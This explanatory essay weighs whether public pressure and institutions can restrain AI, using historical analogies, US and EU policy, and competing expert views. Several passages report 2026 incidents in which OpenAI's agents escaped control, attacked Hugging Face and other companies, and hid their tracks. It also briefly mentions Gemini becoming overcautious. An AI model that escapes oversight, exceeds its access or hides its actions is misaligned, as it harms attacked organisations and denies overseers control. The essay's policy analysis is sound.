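Early image generators tended to show doctors and executives as white men, and researchers and journalists criticised them for it. Google tuned its Gemini model to show a wider range of people. In February 2024, users found that Gemini also did this for historical scenes, and produced black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google apologised and stopped Gemini from generating images of people, then began restoring the feature six months later.

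The episode combined a technical failure with a disagreement about values. The technical failure was that the model produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers, which hardly anyone wanted. Google explained that its tuning had failed to account for cases where showing a range of people was plainly wrong, and that the model had also become far more cautious than intended. A better-controlled model could have varied its pictures of doctors and still depicted the soldiers accurately. The disagreement was over what a typical doctor should look like, which cannot be settled by better engineering. The pictures could reflect the profession today, the whole population, or the training data, and each choice would offend some people.

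The American government took up the complaint in July 2025, when President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, and one of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order applies only to models the government buys, but a developer may prefer to adjust its main model rather than maintain a separate one for officials.

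Colorado's original AI Act pushed the other way, because its duty of care covered even unintended differences in how software affects groups. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump objected that the Act might force models to produce false results to avoid such differences. A company that adjusted a hiring model to reject fewer black applicants might therefore have satisfied Colorado regulators but drawn objections from the Trump administration. China has made a third demand since 2023, requiring public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

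The same training methods can serve any of these demands, so progress in alignment makes a developer more responsive to whoever has power over it, whether that is the public or a government with large contracts to award. Published rules give some protection to outsiders, who can see when a rule changes and ask who wanted the change. The 2025 order lets companies meet part of its neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political even-handedness, though they also had commercial reasons to do so. People who disagree about politics will disagree about what a neutral answer looks like, but they can still see what each company measured.

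## The case that these checks are enough, and the case that they are not

Public pressure has restrained other powerful technologies, often while people still disagreed about what they wanted from those technologies. These cases are some of the best evidence on whether public pressure can restrain AI, although AI differs from each earlier technology in some important way.

### Four earlier technologies

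| Technology | Who objected | What they used | How long it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Leading biologists, then residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts | A voluntary pause, conditions on research grants, a city ordinance | Two years from first warning to national rules | Steered |
| Nuclear power | Local residents, environmental groups, some scientists | Licensing hearings, lawsuits, referendums | A decade or more; Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 | Slowed or ended in some countries, not in others |
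| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Environmental groups, shoppers, some farmers | Pressure on supermarkets, vetoes by national governments | Two years from first large imports to a halt in approvals | Farming mostly stayed outside Europe |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Atmospheric chemists, then consumers | Falling sales, national bans, a treaty | 13 years from first warning to treaty | Almost entirely replaced |

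Biologists working with recombinant DNA began by restraining themselves. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories worldwide to suspend certain experiments because some researchers feared that putting new genes into bacteria might create new pathogens (Michigan Public, 2025). The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume the experiments. One of them warned that doing nothing would bring a public backlash or legislation, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*.

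The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned the scientists' principles into rules in June 1976. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) notes that on the same day, the Cambridge city council debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. The city settled for a temporary halt, then passed the country's first local ordinance on genetic experiments. Cambridge Day credits that debate with leading to the city's later biotechnology boom. The national rules loosened over the years as the feared dangers did not appear.

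These rules worked mainly through public grants, which frontier AI developers do not need. They were also less effective once there was money to be made. Genentech, a start-up that wanted to produce insulin, built the gene from synthetic DNA, which the rules treated more leniently.

Opponents of nuclear power had more ways to block it, because a reactor needs a site, a licence and years of construction. American campaigners delayed plants through hearings and lawsuits, and each delay added interest to the builder's loans. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a reactor that was already finished. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned more people against the technology, although rising costs and weak demand for electricity had already led American utilities to cancel many orders. France meanwhile built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity.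 Data centres can be blocked or delayed in the same ways as reactors, and local campaigners have begun to do this. But a town that refuses a data centre cannot stop the company from training its model somewhere else.

Genetically modified soya from America reached Europe in late 1996, months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the soya, supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own brands to keep customers, and from 1998 the EU approved no new modified crops for more than five years. Over half of EU countries have since banned growing modified crops, yet Europe still imports millions of tonnes of modified soya for animal feed. Shoppers lost nothing by choosing biscuits without modified soya, whereas a boycott of AI would require people to give up chatbots they find useful.

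The ozone case is the most successful of the four. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Americans bought fewer sprays, and their government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members later helped poorer ones pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

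Chemical companies resisted limits on CFCs until they had substitutes to sell. Compliance was also easy to check. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was still making a banned CFC, and others soon traced much of it to eastern China. Air samples can't reveal a secret training run, and a developer that gave up frontier models would have no substitute to offer its customers.

### Why ordinary institutions might cope

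The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that societies can handle AI much as they handled electricity. They expect AI to take decades to transform an economy, because someone must invent a method, a company must build a product with it, people must start using the product, and organisations must slowly change how they work. Factory owners had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because they first had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption by ordinary businesses was still slow in November 2026, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*.

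Slow adoption gives people time to notice failures. For example, hospitals found that a widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard dangerous competition as an old problem with a known solution. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all neglected safety until regulators made them bear the costs. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more careful rival, Waymo, partly because Cruise lost its licence.

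They admit that this did not happen with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm and regulators were slow to act. A review in the legal journal Jotwell also points out that their argument does not count against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes, so campaigners for fairness and privacy can accept most of it.

The incidents of 2026 showed that AI can be dangerous before companies deploy it. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had written in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face during testing. A year after the guide, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development, been too confident that companies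 would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at cyberattacks.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support their main prediction, that AI will cause small failures before it can cause large ones. The agents were far from able to do serious harm, they hid their tracks badly, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly minor damage. Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to be liable for what their agents do and to invest more in controlling them.

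The argument is strong on visibility when a customer can trace a harm to a product, but weak when the harm begins inside a company. It is also strong on timing for harms that depend on wide adoption. But a criminal can use a capable model to attack a hospital immediately, while the hospital may need years to adopt the same model, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their speed limits do not apply to misuse. On cost, they rely on liability rules that do not yet clearly cover AI agents.

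The case that these checks are enough is strongest on whether competitors in other countries will also be careful. A faulty medical tool harms patients in the country that approved it, so each government has its own reason to be careful, even if other countries are not. The same reasoning explains why there was no international race to build unsafe nuclear power stations. It does not apply to AI agents that attack computers abroad, because the harm falls on other countries.

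Another weakness is the poor state of the institutions themselves. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the American government is bad at ordinary policymaking and has yet to act on measures that most people in the debate support, such as audits and transparency. They conclude that it should improve, but someone who doubts that it will can accept everything they say about technology and still reject their optimism.

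### Why they might fail

Ordinary institutions learn from accidents. Regulators were able to make steamboats safer after boilers exploded because the explosions killed only the people nearby. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody would survive to learn from the accident if a machine more capable than any human permanently escaped control.

A clean record would also be only weak evidence of safety. If each new generation of models had a 2% chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster, there would still be about an 83% chance (0.98⁹) that nine generations in a row would pass safely. The 2% is invented, but the same problem arises with any small risk of a disaster that leaves no survivors.

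Yoshua Bengio is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares that disaster would follow, and his argument does not depend on disaster being likely. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), he, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote that existing governance efforts lacked the means to prevent misuse and recklessness. They asked governments to prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if dangerous abilities appeared. On this view, governments should have the power to stop a developer before they know whether they will need to use it.

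Timing is the strongest part of the case that these checks are not enough. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that agents began to break loose within OpenAI in May, were very active online in June and were hacking other companies by July. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act during this period, and it was still a bill in December. The EU took more than five years to go from drafting the AI Act to being able to fine frontier developers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, told CNN that the danger could rise sharply in 2027 or 2028 if AI systems learn to do AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. If he is right, most legislatures have time for only one serious attempt to regulate AI before then.

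Coxon also described developers who fear slowing down because their rivals would continue. No single country can remove that fear. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. An American law would therefore cover most frontier development, but according to the Mint article, Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind American ones. If the United States alone halted development, it could lose its lead within a few months.

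Some campaigners want a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would not reduce the danger. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced a bill for such a ban in September, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in the United States.

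Any such law would need a workable definition of superintelligence. Miotti describes it as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and no human can control. A regulator cannot test for that before training begins, so the ban would have to rest on something measurable. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This limit is easy to understand, but it would subject many university laboratories to inspection as well as frontier developers.

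Inspectors already check compliance with the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats as the strongest precedents. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nuclear inspectors can rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, while the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread, and openly available models are only months behind the best ones. Advanced chips are something of a bottleneck because very few factories can make them, but more efficient training methods would reduce the number a violator needed.

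A ban also has to look fair to the country that is behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers have concluded from this that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's advantage. China might see a freeze on AI the same way while America has five times its computing capacity.

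A worldwide ban would cover more competitors than any other proposal, but it would probably also take the longest to put in place. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bomb. People who expect a catastrophe within a few years are therefore relying on a kind of agreement that has usually taken much longer. They would answer that governments act faster when they are frightened enough, as they did after scientists found the hole in the ozone layer.

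The size of the risk is the least settled part of the debate. The Korea Times cites Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such figures have no proper basis, because there are no past cases to count and no reliable model to calculate from. They call the risk "speculative", meaning that it might turn out to be zero. Their argument is a good reason to distrust the precise numbers, but a much weaker reason to plan as if the risk were zero, since nobody has shown that it is.

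### Why the pressure might do harm

Some critics worry more about what frightened voters will let governments do than about AI itself. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that officials with the power to shut down dangerous models can also use it against models whose answers they dislike. This fear has some basis, and Cato cites the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic, which the administration had designated a supply-chain risk. Cato would let the government stop a model only after it persuaded a judge, under criteria fixed in advance, that the model could cause a catastrophe.

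Delay is a weaker objection than it seems, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days before anyone at OpenAI noticed, and an emergency hearing of a few hours would have added little to that time. The threshold is a bigger problem. Cato praises a definition of catastrophe in an Anthropic proposal, but it is nearly the same as the one in California's law, which did not cover the attack. A lower or vaguer threshold would have covered it, but would also have given officials the discretion that Cato fears.

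Pressure for safety may also protect the largest companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that developers who want to slow down can do so without anyone's permission, and that when they ask for government help, they are asking for protection from competition. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller developer Cohere, asks why a few dominant firms should set the world's safety standards. Amodei has strengthened their suspicion by asking for an exemption from competition law, although he has a practical reason to ask, since courts might otherwise treat an agreement to slow down as an illegal cartel.

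Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. A compliance programme that costs €5 million a year would take 0.025% of a large company's €20 billion revenue, but half of a start-up's €10 million. Privacy law provides evidence of this effect. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors a week after the GDPR took effect. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Most of the overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

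This objection applies more to Colorado's replacement law, which does not exempt small organisations, than to California's SB 53, which exempts nearly every start-up from most of its duties. Cato also wants federal law to override at least the state rules on developing AI. That would treat all American developers alike, but if Congress cancelled the state laws without an adequate replacement, developers would face hardly any rules.

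The critics also think that the public often fears the wrong thing. Cato considers the claims about data centres' use of water and electricity exaggerated, and proposes a national database so that towns can check them. Germany's closure of nuclear reactors gives some support to the critics' view. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures led to roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year, because the coal and gas plants that replaced the reactors polluted the air. The victims could not protest because they did not know they were victims. The same would be true of patients who died because a useful medical system arrived a year late.

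Public pressure can therefore also suffer from poor visibility, because people react to harms they can see and overlook benefits that never arrive. This is a reason to make the pressure better informed, but it doesn't suggest that developers would control their agents adequately without pressure.

Cato prefers liability as a remedy. A company must normally pay for harm that its employees cause in the course of their work, but this rule does not cover AI agents that it runs internally. Extending the rule to those agents would make developers bear more of the cost of accidents without giving any official the power to shut developers down. However, American courts have limited reach over foreign developers, and no company could fully pay for a disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

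### When a fine deters

Narayanan, Kapoor and Cato all rely on making harm expensive for developers. The example below shows how a large penalty can still fail to change a decision. All the figures are invented except the EU's cap of 3% of worldwide turnover.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion has a new model ready and is considering skipping the last two months of safety tests that the law requires. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. If there is a 10% chance that the regulator finds out, the expected fine is at most €60 million.

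Suppose the model would bring in €150 million a month. Launching two months early would earn €300 million, and skipping the tests to do so would leave the company €240 million better off on average. Breaking the law would be profitable on average whenever it brought the launch forward by more than 12 days.

| What changes | Expected cost | Does skipping the tests pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €60 million | Yes |
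| Chance of detection rises to 30% | €180 million | Yes |
| Chance of detection rises to 60% | €360 million | No |
| Maximum fine rises to 15% of turnover | €300 million | The company breaks even |
| Regulator also orders the company out of the EU market for six months | €310 million | No, but only just |

If a quarter of the company's turnover comes from the EU, as in the last row, six months out of that market would cost it €2.5 billion in sales on top of the fine. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of the fine and the lost sales is €310 million.

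If the fine stays the same, the result reverses once the chance of detection exceeds 50%. Outside evaluators based at the company might raise it that far, but only if they can report their findings to a regulator. Legislators who argue about the size of fines may therefore be neglecting the more important factor, the chance of detection. Real fines are also usually well below the maximum, which makes detection even more important.

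The calculation depends most on the value of an early launch. Mint suggests that a leading developer would gain a month or two before its rivals caught up, but also reports a common belief in the industry that the first company with a fully self-improving model will pull ahead permanently. Even a certain fine of €600 million would not deter managers who valued that lead at €100 billion. To influence them, a government would need the power to stop the launch.

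### What would settle the dispute

The participants disagree about several observable things, including how quickly organisations give AI important work without checking it. Narayanan and Kapoor name the speed of adoption as a key measure. If most hospitals let AI agents prescribe medicines within months of a model's release, their central argument would be seriously weakened. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts rapid change, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control such AI without aligning it.

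Another question is whether AI speeds up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world limits to slow progress, such as the time it takes to test a drug or persuade a company to reorganise. Yudkowsky, Soares and Coxon fear that each generation of models will help build the next one faster. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Amodei takes this possibility seriously enough to have proposed a legal speed limit on it in a second essay on pacing the frontier, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Outsiders could track whether AI is speeding up its own development only if developers published how long comparable improvements took and how much of the work AI had done.

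The incidents of 2026 do little to settle the disagreement, because both sides expected something like them. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that people caught the agents while the damage was small, while Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), treats the same events as warnings that call for immediate action. How people discover the next failures would be better evidence. If an investigator found an agent that had worked unnoticed inside a company for a year, it would be much harder to believe that small, visible failures come first. A long period without such discoveries would be harder to interpret, because well-hidden misbehavior would leave the same record as good behavior.

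Cato's fears are easier to check. If a government gained emergency powers over AI models, anyone could see whether it used those powers against dangerous systems or against companies that had criticised it. Economists could measure whether small developers did worse in places with strict rules than in places without them.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. It is therefore valuable to find out early. They support mandatory incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and expect these measures to help no matter what AI turns out to be like. The measures would also provide much of the missing evidence, most of which developers now hold.
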